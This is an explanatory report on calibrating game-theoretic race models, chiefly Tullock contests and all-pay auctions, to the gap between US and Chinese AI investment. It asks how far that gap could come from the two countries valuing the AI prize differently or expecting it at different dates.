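# Calibrating race models with differing beliefs to US and Chinese AI investment

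## The question and the ideas it rests on

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which rivals choose how much to spend on winning a prize that mostly goes to one of them. Economists built early versions around 1980 to study firms competing for a patent, and political scientists have long used related games to study arms races. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one about teams competing to build a powerful AI. A small literature has followed, much of it with the United States and China in mind.

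American firms clearly spend several times as much on AI as Chinese firms do. Asia Times put the 2026 AI capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at roughly $650 billion, against about $53 billion over three years from Alibaba, the most ambitious Chinese investor. (Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres.) The comparison is crude, since it covers four American firms over one year and one Chinese firm over three. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business outlet, also describes capex as exploding in the United States and AI investment as sputtering in China.

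Analysts often add that the two countries want different things from AI. According to the bank JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most advanced models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that adoption, and building AI into physical systems, will matter more. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly argues that Americans expect transformative gains soon and think those gains justify historic levels of investment, while China spreads narrower investments over manufacturing and consumer products.

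Americans may spend more because they expect more, but that alone does not explain the size of the gap in spending. In a race, each side's spending depends on the other's, so American expectations can change Chinese spending too. The direction of that change is not obvious, because a rival's surge might spur a country on or persuade it to give up. Under stated assumptions, a race model can calculate how far apart the two sides' expectations would have to be to produce the gap, but it cannot show that expectations are the true cause. CSIS itself warns that the talk of rival theories captures a real difference but obscures others, such as industrial policy and the depth of capital markets.

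### The parts of a race model

The players here are two countries, each treated as a single decision-maker. This is a strong simplification, since firms do most of the spending. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the same simplification in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They assume that countries guide the pace of development, and they leave out the tactics of individual firms.

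Each player chooses an effort, meaning a real input such as usable computing power. Spending is the money paid for that input. When one side pays more than the other for the same computing power, equal spending does not mean equal effort.

The prize, V, is what a player believes winning is worth today, over and above losing, after allowing for delay and doubt.

A success function turns the two players' efforts into chances of winning. Under the harshest rule, the player who puts in more effort always wins. The best-studied alternative is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, and *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) compares the two. Under Tullock's rule, a player's chance of winning, or share of the prize, equals their share of the total effort. Someone who puts in twice their rival's effort wins two times in three, and each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Many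 models raise each effort to a power r, which sets how decisive a lead is. Setting r = 1 gives the rule just described, while at r = 2 the same two-to-one lead wins four times in five.

The last idea is equilibrium, a pair of efforts from which neither player would gain by changing its own effort alone. In an invented contest under Tullock's rule, the prize is worth 100 to each side and effort costs 1 per unit. If each side spends 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 25. If one side raises its effort to 30 while the other stays at 25, its chance rises to about 55 percent, but its expected gain falls to 24.5. If it cuts its effort to 20 instead, its expected gain falls to 24.4. So the equilibrium is 25 each, and together the players spend half the value of the prize. Both would do better by agreeing to spend 1 each, but each would then want to break the agreement,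 which is why so much of the literature is about pauses and treaties.

### AGI-focused and application-focused expectations

Abraham and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could replace human thinking in nearly all work that matters to an economy or an army. An AGI-focused player expects AGI fairly soon and expects whoever has it first to keep much of the benefit. Two American examples, both cited in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), are a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI and a national AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

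An application-focused player expects the gains from AI to come from using current and somewhat better models in factories, offices and phones. Each gain is smaller than the gain from AGI would be, but it arrives sooner. This player may think AGI is distant or doubtful, or that it is valuable but easy to copy once someone else has built it.

The definition of the prize matters for that last possibility, because the prize is the difference between what a government expects from winning the race and what it expects from losing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one government expects AI to add $10 trillion to its economy if it wins and $9.5 trillion if it loses. Its prize is only half a trillion dollars. A second government that expects $3 trillion from winning and nothing from losing has a prize six times as large. A government can therefore have a very high opinion of AI and still have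 a small prize. The RAND game allows for this because the country that comes second also receives a payoff, from adopting the AGI that its rival built.

Neither label describes a whole country. Alibaba's commitment is the largest Chinese figure in the spending comparison above, yet the firm says it has the AGI-focused goal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of a ban on superintelligence cite Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence backed by over $53 billion of investment.

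Players with these two outlooks can disagree about how much winning is worth (unequal prizes) or about when the prize will arrive (unequal dates). In a model where everyone chooses once, a date matters only through discounting, the marking down of later gains, so a disagreement about dates amounts to a disagreement about the prize's present value. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a prize five years off is worth nearly four fifths of its full value today, and the same prize twenty years off is worth less than two fifths. In a model that runs over time, the two disagreements are not equivalent, because a player who expects the prize late can also delay spending.

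### Disagreement without secrets

Two people can read the same racing form and bet on different horses. If each knows the other has read nothing more, neither learns anything from the other's bet. But if one of them may have talked to someone at the stable, a large bet by that person is evidence about the horse's chances.

Players with differing beliefs hold different expectations and know it, but neither has secret information. Under private information, at least one player knows something the other doesn't, so a Chinese planner who saw American capex climb would wonder what the Americans had seen and move some way towards their view. Under differing beliefs, the planner already knows that Americans expect AGI soon. The spending only confirms this and gives the planner no news about AGI, but the planner still responds to the rival's effort. The mathematics is also simpler, because each side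 knows both prizes.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that reasonable experts disagree about AGI on substantive grounds and may continue to disagree until events settle the matter. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) goes further and treats the dispute over whether AGI would transform society as largely philosophical, a disagreement about how technological change works in general. Both works are about experts and commentators, so extending their conclusions to governments is a guess, though a fair one.

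AI developers also have real secrets. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms whose newest capabilities stay hidden until they deploy them, and find that this delay makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. It is therefore easier to justify assuming differing beliefs about what AGI is worth and when it will come than about who is ahead.

The assumption also doesn't explain how beliefs change. Belief convergence, in which one side comes to share the other's expectation, has to come from outside the model, through new evidence or persuasion. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the narrative of a race spreads.

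### Calibration and its two directions

A race model needs values for its parameters before it can produce numerical results. Calibration means choosing those values from outside evidence, or choosing them so that the model reproduces certain facts. Statistical estimation instead finds the values that best fit many observations and measures how far chance could have shifted them. This can't be done for a single race between two countries that is still under way. Calibrated values therefore come without error bars, so researchers usually vary them and see how the results change.

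Roussel and colleagues calibrate from outside evidence when they set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The second method, fitting to chosen facts, is easiest to see in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which concerns three AI labs rather than two countries. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, marks which parameters are assumed and which are fitted. Gan assumes the discount rate and also assumes that the contested prize is half of what the industry stands to gain. Gan then imposes the outcome that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, and solves backwards for how sensitive the contest must be to arrival dates for labs to choose that share. The result implies that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

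This exercise has two limitations that also matter when calibrating a model to countries. First, the imposed behaviour determines only the product of contest sensitivity and prize share. A large prize that depends loosely on speed produces the same racing as a smaller prize that depends on it tightly, so one of the two values has to come from another source. Second, fitting can determine the result in advance. In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for about 94 percent of the gap between a racing lab's incentive to hurry and the incentive under a common rule, but Gan notes that the calibration target largely determines this figure. Changing the prize share and refitting to the same target therefore cannot test the 94 percent figure.

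A race model can be calibrated to the United States and China in either direction, from beliefs to spending or from spending to beliefs. Under Tullock's rule with equal costs, the ratio of the two equilibrium efforts equals the ratio of the two prizes. If surveys, official plans and forecasts suggested that Americans value winning five times as highly as the Chinese do, the model would predict five times the American spending, which could be compared with actual capex. In the other direction, if American capex were five times Chinese capex, one would infer that the American prize must be five times the Chinese one, and would then need to check whether anyone holds such beliefs.

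Both directions have weaknesses. The forward one depends on good evidence about beliefs, and governments do not usually publish a dollar value for beating a rival to AGI. The backward one nearly always gives a number, whatever the real cause of the gap. If Chinese firms spend less because they cannot buy the chips they want, the calculation still gives a low Chinese prize. The backward direction does sometimes fail to give a number, which is informative. In Gan's model, if the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months, no value of the sensitivity makes labs settle on the imposed 50 percent.

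Figures used to fit the model cannot also test it. A modeller who sets the American prize at five times the Chinese one because American firms spend five times as much learns nothing when the model then predicts that ratio. A test needs a fact that the fitting did not use, such as separate evidence on beliefs, or the two sides' total spending if the fitting used only the ratio.

### The gap in published models

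The mathematics for such an exercise already exists. In the standard Tullock contest, as described in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), each player has its own valuation of the prize and its own cost of effort. Models of the AI race have seldom let these differ between players.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and therefore perceive the same benefits and risks. Their possible extensions include unequal payoffs and a split in which the United States concentrates on frontier models while China concentrates on spreading their use. They also list incomplete information separately from differing perceptions, which can arise even when both countries have the same information. This is the distinction drawn above between private information and differing beliefs. Each country in their game also chooses only between a baseline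 and an accelerated pace, so the game has no amount of spending to compare with capex.

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues modeled when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, one country can lead the other in capability, but both countries attach the same value to winning and the same cost to losing control of the technology. They leave asymmetric beliefs about that cost to future work and do not mention asymmetric beliefs about the prize or its date.

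Most other recent models vary something else. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the number of firms and each firm's resources. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does name the United States and China and adds sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. Payoffs are symmetric in both *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In the latter, a firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop.

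Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) comes closest. It models a pause agreement between a leading country and a follower. Its equations allow the value of strategic control to differ between the two, but Gan gives both countries the same illustrative number in the worked example, saying that no evidence guides the choice.

Nine searches of preprints and the web, up to early December 2026, found no model in which the United States and China hold different beliefs about the size of the prize or its date. The search was small and could have missed one.

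## When the two sides value the prize differently

In the previous section's invented contest, both players valued the prize at 100 and each spent 25. Suppose instead that one player, High, thinks winning is worth 90 more than losing, while the other, Low, thinks it is worth 30 more. Each knows the other's valuation and keeps its own. The units and the three-to-one ratio are arbitrary. All the numbers for High and Low below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published study.

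Economists have studied contests like this for decades, often to model lobbying or elections. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties that value office differently and whose chances of winning are proportional to their advertising.

### Solving for the equilibrium

Write x for a player's effort and V for its prize. Under Tullock's rule with decisiveness r, player i wins with probability

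pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (xᵢʳ + xⱼʳ).

Each unit of effort costs player i an amount cᵢ, so its spending is sᵢ = cᵢxᵢ. The player wants to make pᵢVᵢ − cᵢxᵢ as large as possible, which means adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. By calculus, one more unit raises the chance of winning by r pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / xᵢ. Multiplying that by the prize, setting it equal to cᵢ and rearranging gives

sᵢ = r pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) Vᵢ.

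With only two players, one side's chance of losing is the other side's chance of winning, so p(1 − p) is the same number for both. So is r. Dividing one player's equation by the other's therefore cancels everything except the prizes:

sᵢ / sⱼ = Vᵢ / Vⱼ.

High spends three times as much as Low, whatever r is and whatever either of them pays for effort.

The chances of winning do depend on r and on costs. Effort is spending divided by unit cost, and putting that back into the success function gives the odds:

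pᵢ / pⱼ = [(Vᵢ / cᵢ) / (Vⱼ / cⱼ)]ʳ.

With r = 1 and a unit cost of 1 on both sides, the odds are three to one, so High wins 75 percent of the time. High spends 16.9 and Low spends 5.6. After subtracting this spending, High expects to gain 50.6 and Low 1.9. Together they spend 22.5, half of what two players would spend if both valued the prize at 90.

These expected gains are each player's own estimate. If the players have different tastes, both estimates could be right, but if they hold different beliefs about the same prize, at least one is wrong. The equilibrium is the same in either case, because effort depends only on what the players think when they choose it. Suppose winning turns out to be worth 30 to High as well. High has overspent but still gains 5.6 on average, compared with 7.5 if both sides had known the true value.

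The proportionality also holds under rules other than Tullock's. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, prove it for contests where the chances depend only on the ratio of the two efforts, provided that extra effort brings diminishing returns. Each player's effort is its own prize times a factor that both players share. For Tullock's rule the factor is r p(1 − p), and they note that their formula then reduces to one that Nti had already published. The total of 22.5 also agrees with the formula for total effort in Sahm (2022), *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*. The proportionality can fail when the chances depend on the difference between the efforts.

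The same equations also give the prizes from spending. If r = 1 and costs are equal, High's prize is the square of total spending divided by Low's spending, and Low's prize is the same square divided by High's spending. Spending of 16.9 by High and 5.6 by Low therefore implies prizes of 90 and 30. If r were 0.5, the same spending would imply prizes of about 145 and 48. So an analyst who knows only the spending can recover the ratio of the prizes, but needs r and the costs to recover their size.

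### Why costs cancel, and when they don't

The price of effort doesn't affect relative spending, because 1 percent more money buys 1 percent more effort at any fixed price. In the contest at 75 to 25 with r = 1, a player that raises its effort by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about 0.19 percentage points, whether it is the favourite or the underdog. That increase is worth 0.17 to High and 0.06 to Low. Each player adds effort until the next 1 percent costs as much as the increase is worth to it, so 1 percent of High's spending must be 0.17 and 1 percent of Low's must be 0.06.

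If Low pays twice as much as High for each unit of effort, High's chance of winning rises to 86 percent, and spending falls to 11.0 for High and 3.7 for Low. If High instead pays three times as much as Low, the two exert equal effort and have equal chances, and spending rises to 22.5 and 7.5. The spending ratio is three to one in both cases, but a hard limit on quantity changes it. If Low cannot get more than 3 units of effort at any price, High's best reply is 13.4 units, and High spends four and a half times as much as Low with the prizes unchanged.

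*Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), which applies the theory to sport, has a similar two-player solution in which the odds depend on each side's prize divided by its cost. Because the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, the odds are proportional only to the square root of one side's prize-to-cost ratio relative to the other's. Spending is still proportional to the prizes because the cost curve has the same curvature for both players.

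If the curvature, r, differs between the players, their spending ratio no longer equals the ratio of the values they put on the prize. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), a survey of unequal contests, separates a player's motivation, the value it puts on the prize, from its strength, how much its effort achieves. The survey describes three ways theorists have represented differences in strength: a coefficient that multiplies a player's effort, a different unit cost, or a different exponent. Only a different exponent changes the spending ratio, because each player's spending then includes its own r as a factor. If Low's exponent is half of High's and High values the prize three times as much, High spends six times as much as Low.

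This way of inferring prizes from spending assumes that doubling computing power would improve both countries' odds by the same factor. If one country gained less from each doubling, perhaps because it was short of engineers or data, the gap in spending would overstate the gap in prizes.

### Favourites and underdogs

In the Tullock contest, a player's response to a rival's surge depends on whether the player is the favourite, with a better than even chance of winning, or the underdog. With equal costs, High is the favourite. The table shows what happens at r = 1 when one prize changes and the other stays fixed.

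| High's prize | Low's prize | High spends | Low spends | High's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 30 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 75% |
| 180 | 30 | 22.0 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 90 | 60 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 60% |
| 90 | 90 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 50% |

If High values the prize twice as much, it spends more and Low spends less. If Low values the prize twice as much, both spend more. High's spending rises almost as much in the second case as in the first, even though its own valuation has not changed.

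Both results come from the term p(1 − p), which measures how close the contest is. It is largest when the chances are even, which is also when extra effort shifts the chances most. If the favourite comes to value the prize more, it pulls further ahead, and the underdog cuts back because it gains less from each unit of effort. If the underdog comes to value the prize more, it closes the gap, and the favourite raises its effort too because it now gains more from each unit.

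Low's best reply to High's effort starts small, because beating an idle rival takes little effort. It rises to a peak of 7.5, when High also exerts 7.5, and then falls as High exerts more. If High exerts 30 or more, Low does best by doing nothing. At the equilibrium High exerts 16.9, well past 7.5, so a further increase by High deters Low. High's own best reply rises until Low exerts 22.5. Low exerts only 5.6 at the equilibrium, so an increase by Low provokes High to exert more.

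Published summaries disagree on this point. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Stein as showing that both players' efforts rise with the highest valuation. That can't be right for two players at r = 1, whether or not it holds with more players. By the formula, the underdog's effort falls from 5.6 to 3.7 when the favourite's prize doubles. Total effort still rises when either player's prize rises.

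High's spending also has a ceiling. At r = 1 with equal costs, it equals Low's prize multiplied by the square of High's chance of winning. That chance cannot exceed 100 percent, so High never spends more than Low's prize of 30, even if it thinks winning is worth a million. It has no reason to spend more, because when High's prize is that large, Low spends very little. The ceiling also holds for higher values of r. Below r = 1 it disappears, although High's spending still grows more slowly than its prize. Where the ceiling applies, very heavy spending by the favourite implies that the underdog's prize is large too.

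### When one player commits first

So far the players have chosen at the same time. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, considers the case where one player commits to an effort first and the other responds. He finds that a favourite who commits first chooses more effort than it would in simultaneous play, and an underdog who commits first chooses less.

High and Low are a rather extreme case of this pattern. If High moves first, it commits to 30, the level at which Low gives up. High then wins for certain and keeps 60, compared with 50.6 in the simultaneous game. If Low moves first, it commits to only 2.5, less than half of its usual 5.6, which lets High reduce its own commitment to 12.5. Low's expected gain rises from 1.9 to 2.5 and High's rises to 62.5, so both prefer that Low go first.

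The three-to-one rule does not hold in either case. High outspends Low by five to one when Low leads, and Low spends nothing when High leads. An analyst who saw spending of 12.5 and 2.5 and assumed simultaneous choice would conclude that High's prize was five times Low's. Data centres take years to build and are hard to put to other uses, so a country that builds early has made something like Dixit's commitment. The ratio of US to Chinese spending may therefore reflect who moved first as well as how much each side values the prize.

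Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested Dixit's theory in the laboratory and found partial support. Favourites who moved first spent more than in the simultaneous equilibrium, and underdogs often, but not always, chose the best reply. Total spending was significantly higher than in that equilibrium, as in the example of High and Low, where the total rises from 22.5 to 30 when High moves first.

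### How decisive a lead can be

At first, raising r makes both players try harder. Past a certain point, the underdog's position becomes so poor that the equilibrium falls apart.

At the equilibrium, Low's expected net gain is its chance of winning times its prize, minus its spending. Substituting the spending formula turns this into pV(1 − rq), where p and V are Low's chance and prize and q is High's chance. The gain is negative whenever rq is greater than 1, and Low would then do better to stay at home. With equal costs, the condition for Low to take part is

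r ≤ 1 + kʳ,

where k is the smaller prize divided by the larger. Sahm states the same limit and draws on work by Ewerhart to describe what lies on either side of it. For High and Low, k is one third and the limit comes out at about 1.25. With equal prizes the limit is 2, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, worked out what the players do beyond that. As the prizes move further apart, the limit falls towards 1. If costs differ, k becomes the ratio of prize per unit of cost.

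When r = 1.5, which is over the limit, the formulas would have Low spend 6.1 for a chance worth only 4.8, so Low drops out. But then High has no reason to spend more than a token amount, and Low can profitably come back in. There is therefore no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning no pair of fixed efforts that neither player would want to change.

There is still an equilibrium in which at least one side is unpredictable. For r between the limit and 2, High always chooses the same effort, while Low sometimes competes and sometimes stays out. At r = 1.5, High's effort is always 15.9. Low competes a little more than half the time, with an effort of 10 when it does.

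| r | High's chance | High's expected spending | Low's expected spending | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 63% | 10.4 | 3.5 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 75% | 16.9 | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 18.1 | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 15.9 | 5.3 | 21.2 |
| 2 and above | 83% | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

High's chance of winning rises until r = 2 and then stays constant, as Sahm reports for any pair of unequal prizes. Total spending rises and then falls, so a more winner-takes-all race isn't necessarily more expensive. Once the underdog starts to stay out, the favourite can win more often for less money. The spending ratio stays at three to one throughout, but above the limit it is a ratio of average spending.

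Using the model doesn't require choosing between equilibria. *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* (Ewerhart 2017) proves that the equilibrium is unique for r up to 2, even when the prizes are unequal. For r above 2, every equilibrium has the same expected efforts and chances of winning.

In a single contest, a modeller can avoid randomisation by keeping r at or below 1, where a pure-strategy equilibrium exists however unequal the players are. That limit may not be low enough when the players compete in several contests at once. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two players who compete along several dimensions, with prizes that depend on how many each wins. With three dimensions, the threshold for r that guarantees a unique pure equilibrium for all such prizes and all cost differences drops to one half. If the AI race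 were modelled as separate contests over chips, models and adoption, for example, the simple formulas would hold over a narrower range of r.

### The all-pay auction

Economists call a contest an all-pay auction if the side that makes the greater effort always wins, because both sides pay their bids but only one gets the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that it is the limit of Tullock's contest as the exponent grows without bound.

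No pair of fixed bids can be an equilibrium here, so each player has to bid unpredictably. If Low bids 10, High wants to bid slightly more than 10. Low then wants to bid slightly more than that, and so on up to 30, where Low gives up and High no longer needs to bid anything.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied this kind of contest with unequal prizes, and Baye and colleagues restate the solution and credit it to them. High picks a bid at random between 0 and 30, with every amount equally likely. Low bids nothing with a probability equal to the gap between the prizes divided by the larger prize, here 60/90, or two-thirds. Otherwise, it chooses its bid the same way High does. High therefore spends 15 on average, while Low spends 5 on average because it bids only a third of the time.

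Neither player can do better by changing its strategy. If High bids 12, it wins when Low stays out or bids less than 12, which happens 80 percent of the time. Its expected winnings are 72, which leaves 60 after paying the bid. A bid of 24 wins 93 percent of the time, but the expected gain after paying the bid is still 60. If Low bids 12, it wins 40 percent of the time, and its expected winnings are also 12. Low breaks even on average at every other bid up to 30 too, so it does as well by staying out as by competing.

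High's average spending is half of Low's prize and does not depend on its own. If High came to value winning at 180, it would still spend 15 on average. Low would stay out five times in six instead of two in three, and its average spending would halve to 2.5. The spending ratio would therefore double to six to one, matching the ratio of the prizes, entirely because Low spends less. Under Tullock's rule at r = 1, High would account for most of the change in spending, measured in money.

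Costs cancel in this contest too. Baye and colleagues show that a player with a higher cost of effort behaves like a player with a smaller prize. If Low's effort costs twice as much as High's, Low competes as though its prize were 15. Average spending falls to 7.5 for High and 2.5 for Low, which is again a ratio of three to one.

Hillman and Riley used their model to explain why few parties take an active part in lobbying contests and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. A low-value contender often doesn't find it worthwhile to compete. The model is harder to apply to two countries, because its predictions are averages over many plays and a race between two particular countries happens only once. In a single play, High might bid 3 and Low might bid 28. Almost any pair of bids up to 30 is consistent with the theory, so one observed spending ratio is much weaker evidence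 about the prizes here than it is under Tullock's rule with a low r. The model's probabilities are also more naturally read as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do, since it is hard to imagine a government choosing its investment budget at random.

### What the loser gets

Let W be what a player receives if it wins and L what it receives if it loses. Its expected payoff is L + p(W − L) − s. The player gets L whether it wins or loses, so only the gap W − L, which is its prize V, affects how hard it tries.

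High and Low might therefore agree that AI is worth 90 to the winner. High thinks the loser gets nothing. Low thinks the loser can soon copy the winner's technology and collect 60, which leaves a gap of 30 between winning and losing. They spend 16.9 and 5.6, as before, although they disagree only about how easy AI is to copy. An analyst cannot tell this from a disagreement about the value of AI itself by looking at spending, and would need to know what each side expects to get from coming second.

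If High came to agree that the loser could collect 60, the prizes would be equal and each side would spend 7.5. High would spend less than half as much as before, Low would spend a third more, and High's expected payoff would rise from 50.6 to 67.5. If copying instead halved both original gaps, to 45 and 15, spending would fall to 8.4 for High and 2.8 for Low. Changing both gaps by the same proportion changes how much each side spends but not the ratio of High's spending to Low's.

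Fear of losing has the opposite effect. A government that expects to gain 90 by winning and to lose 90 by coming second, perhaps because it expects the winner to dominate it, has a prize of 180. Its opponent's prize is still 30, so the fearful side spends 22.0 and the other side 3.7, as in the second row of the earlier table of prizes. Even a government that saw no benefit in winning could have a large prize if it feared losing enough.

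What the loser can copy may also depend on how much the winner has invested. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2007) analyse contests between identical players in which one player's effort affects the other's payoff, with research races among the applications. V is then no longer a fixed number, because a rival's investment makes second place more attractive. Suppose the loser recovers half the value of the winner's effort, and go back to r = 1 with original gaps of 90 and 30. High's large effort raises Low's payoff from losing much more than Low's small effort raises High's. In equilibrium, High spends 14.4 and Low spends 3.7. Inferring the gaps from this spending would exaggerate the disagreement between the two sides, because the spending ratio is nearly four to one while the original gaps differ by three to one.

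## When the two sides expect the prize at different dates

High and Low, the players in the last section's example, valued winning at 90 and 30. A difference in when they expect the prize could by itself explain that gap. Suppose both think the prize will be worth 148 when it arrives, but High expects it in five years and Low in sixteen. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, it is worth 90 to High today and 30 to Low, and the formulas for unequal prizes apply unchanged.

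That holds only if each side chooses its effort once and neither thinks its own effort brings the date closer. Numbers below that have no named source were calculated for this report from invented inputs.

### Turning a date into a prize

Let B be the final benefit, meaning what winning is worth over and above losing on the day the prize arrives. A player who is certain that this day is T years away, and who discounts at a rate ρ, has a prize of

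V = B e^(−ρT).

If two players agree on B and ρ, the ratio of their prizes depends only on the gap between their expected dates. Dates five and sixteen years away give the same ratio as dates twenty and thirty-one years away, because both gaps are eleven years. One prize is three times the other when the gap is 1.1/ρ years.

| Discount rate | Gap in dates that makes one prize three times the other |
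| --- | --- |
| 3% | 37 years |
| 5% | 22 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 20% | 5.5 years |

The discount rate therefore matters as much as the dates. Gan assumes 0.25 percent a month for AI labs, or about 3 percent a year. At that rate, even a thirty-year disagreement about when AGI will arrive would not make the prize worth three times as much to one side as to the other. Players who agree about AI may also value the prize differently because one is more patient. If both expect it in fifteen years, but one discounts at 5 percent a year and the other at a little over 12, the ratio is again three to one.

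Few people are certain of a date. A simple alternative is that the prize has the same chance of arriving in every year, however long the wait has already been. If it arrives at a constant yearly rate λ, its value today is

V = B λ/(λ + ρ).

A median wait of m years corresponds to a λ of about 0.69/m. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a player whose median wait is five years values the prize at 58 percent of B, and one whose median wait is twenty years values it at 26 percent. The first value is about 2.3 times the second, compared with 4.5 times if the prize arrived at fixed dates of five and twenty years.

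Most of the difference comes from the player who expects a long wait. Someone who is sure that AGI is twenty years off sees no chance of it in the next five, while someone with a median of twenty years and the same chance every year sees a 16 percent chance. With constant chances, a higher discount rate raises the ratio of the two prize values, but never past 4, the ratio of the two median waits. To get a ratio of 3 at a 10 percent discount rate when one side's median is five years, the other side's would have to be 29. A survey that reports only median dates is therefore not enough to calibrate the prizes, because their values also depend on the spread around the median.

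Both formulas also assume that the players can't affect the date. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes a patent race in which they can, because each firm's investment sets its constant rate of discovery. If the rate is proportional to investment and the firms are very patient, the race reduces to a Tullock contest. If they are impatient, discounting lowers the prize's expected value to each firm, as an extra contestant would.

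Suppose two players in such a race agree that the final benefit is 100 and discount at 10 percent a year, but disagree about how quickly effort produces discoveries. Given the total effort in equilibrium, one expects a median wait of five years and the other expects twenty. The first spends 24.6 and the second 0.9, a ratio of 28 to one. If the expected waits are one year and four, the ratio is only 1.2 to one. A player who thinks the prize is remote whatever anyone does expects to gain little from more effort. When both players think the prize is close, discounting hardly matters, so they spend similar amounts. The conversion from dates to prizes is therefore safe only when each country thinks its own spending has little effect on the date.

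### The same spending from different beliefs

In the contest between High and Low, Low spends 5.6 because its prize is 30. Many different beliefs lead to a prize of 30 at a 10 percent discount rate.

| What Low believes | Final benefit | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is as valuable as High thinks, but much later | 148 | 16 years |
| AGI will come when High thinks, but is worth a third as much | 49 | 5 years |
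| AGI has a one-in-three chance of coming when High thinks, and otherwise never comes | 148 | 5 years |
| Applications will bring a modest gain almost at once | 33 | 1 year |

High spends 16.9 and Low spends 5.6 in every row. The last row represents the application-focused player described at the start, and the first represents a firm believer in AGI who thinks everyone else is too early. One year's spending, however accurately measured, is not enough to distinguish these two players, because B, T, ρ and the chance of success affect spending only through V.

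### Evidence that could separate them

A fixed-date prize becomes more valuable as its date approaches, by ρ a year. Suppose, as a simplification, that High and Low repeat their contest each year with updated prizes. If Low expects the same prize as High but later, both prizes grow by 10 percent a year and the spending ratio stays at three to one. Over the five years to just before High's date, Low's spending rises by 65 percent to 9.3, and High's reaches 27.8. If Low instead expects modest gains from applications that renew every year, its prize stays at 30. Low's spending then falls by a quarter over the same period, to 4.2, because High's growing prize makes the contest more lopsided. High's spending reaches 20.8.

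A side whose spending stays flat may still believe in AGI. If it thinks the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant, the expected wait never gets shorter, so the prize doesn't become more valuable to it over time.

Effort also rises over time in models where research accumulates. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) solved a race between identical firms that build up knowledge until one succeeds or a final date passes. By Reinganum's formula, each firm's effort grows faster than the discount rate throughout the race. Because cost rises with the square of effort, spending grows more than twice as fast as the discount rate. This pattern arises partly because the model assumes that the reward has the same present value whenever it comes. Delay therefore lowers the present value of research costs but not of the reward, and its only penalty is that a rival may succeed first.

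Responses to news about AI progress should show more quickly whether a side expects AGI late or is focused on applications, with a prize that doesn't depend on AGI. In the earlier example with constant yearly chances and median waits of five and twenty years, suppose a breakthrough convinces both sides that AGI is twice as likely each year. The prize's discounted value rises by 59 percent for the late side and 26 percent for the early side, because the longer expected wait had reduced it more for the late side. Under Tullock's rule with r = 1, the late side's spending rises by 72 percent. If that side is instead an application-focused player, its spending falls by 10 percent because its rival spends more. The direction of the response would therefore help distinguish the two cases even if its size were hard to measure.

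Financial markets offer a real example of inferring beliefs from reactions to news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. It sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a crowd forecasting site, moved earlier or later. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the forecast date moved earlier.

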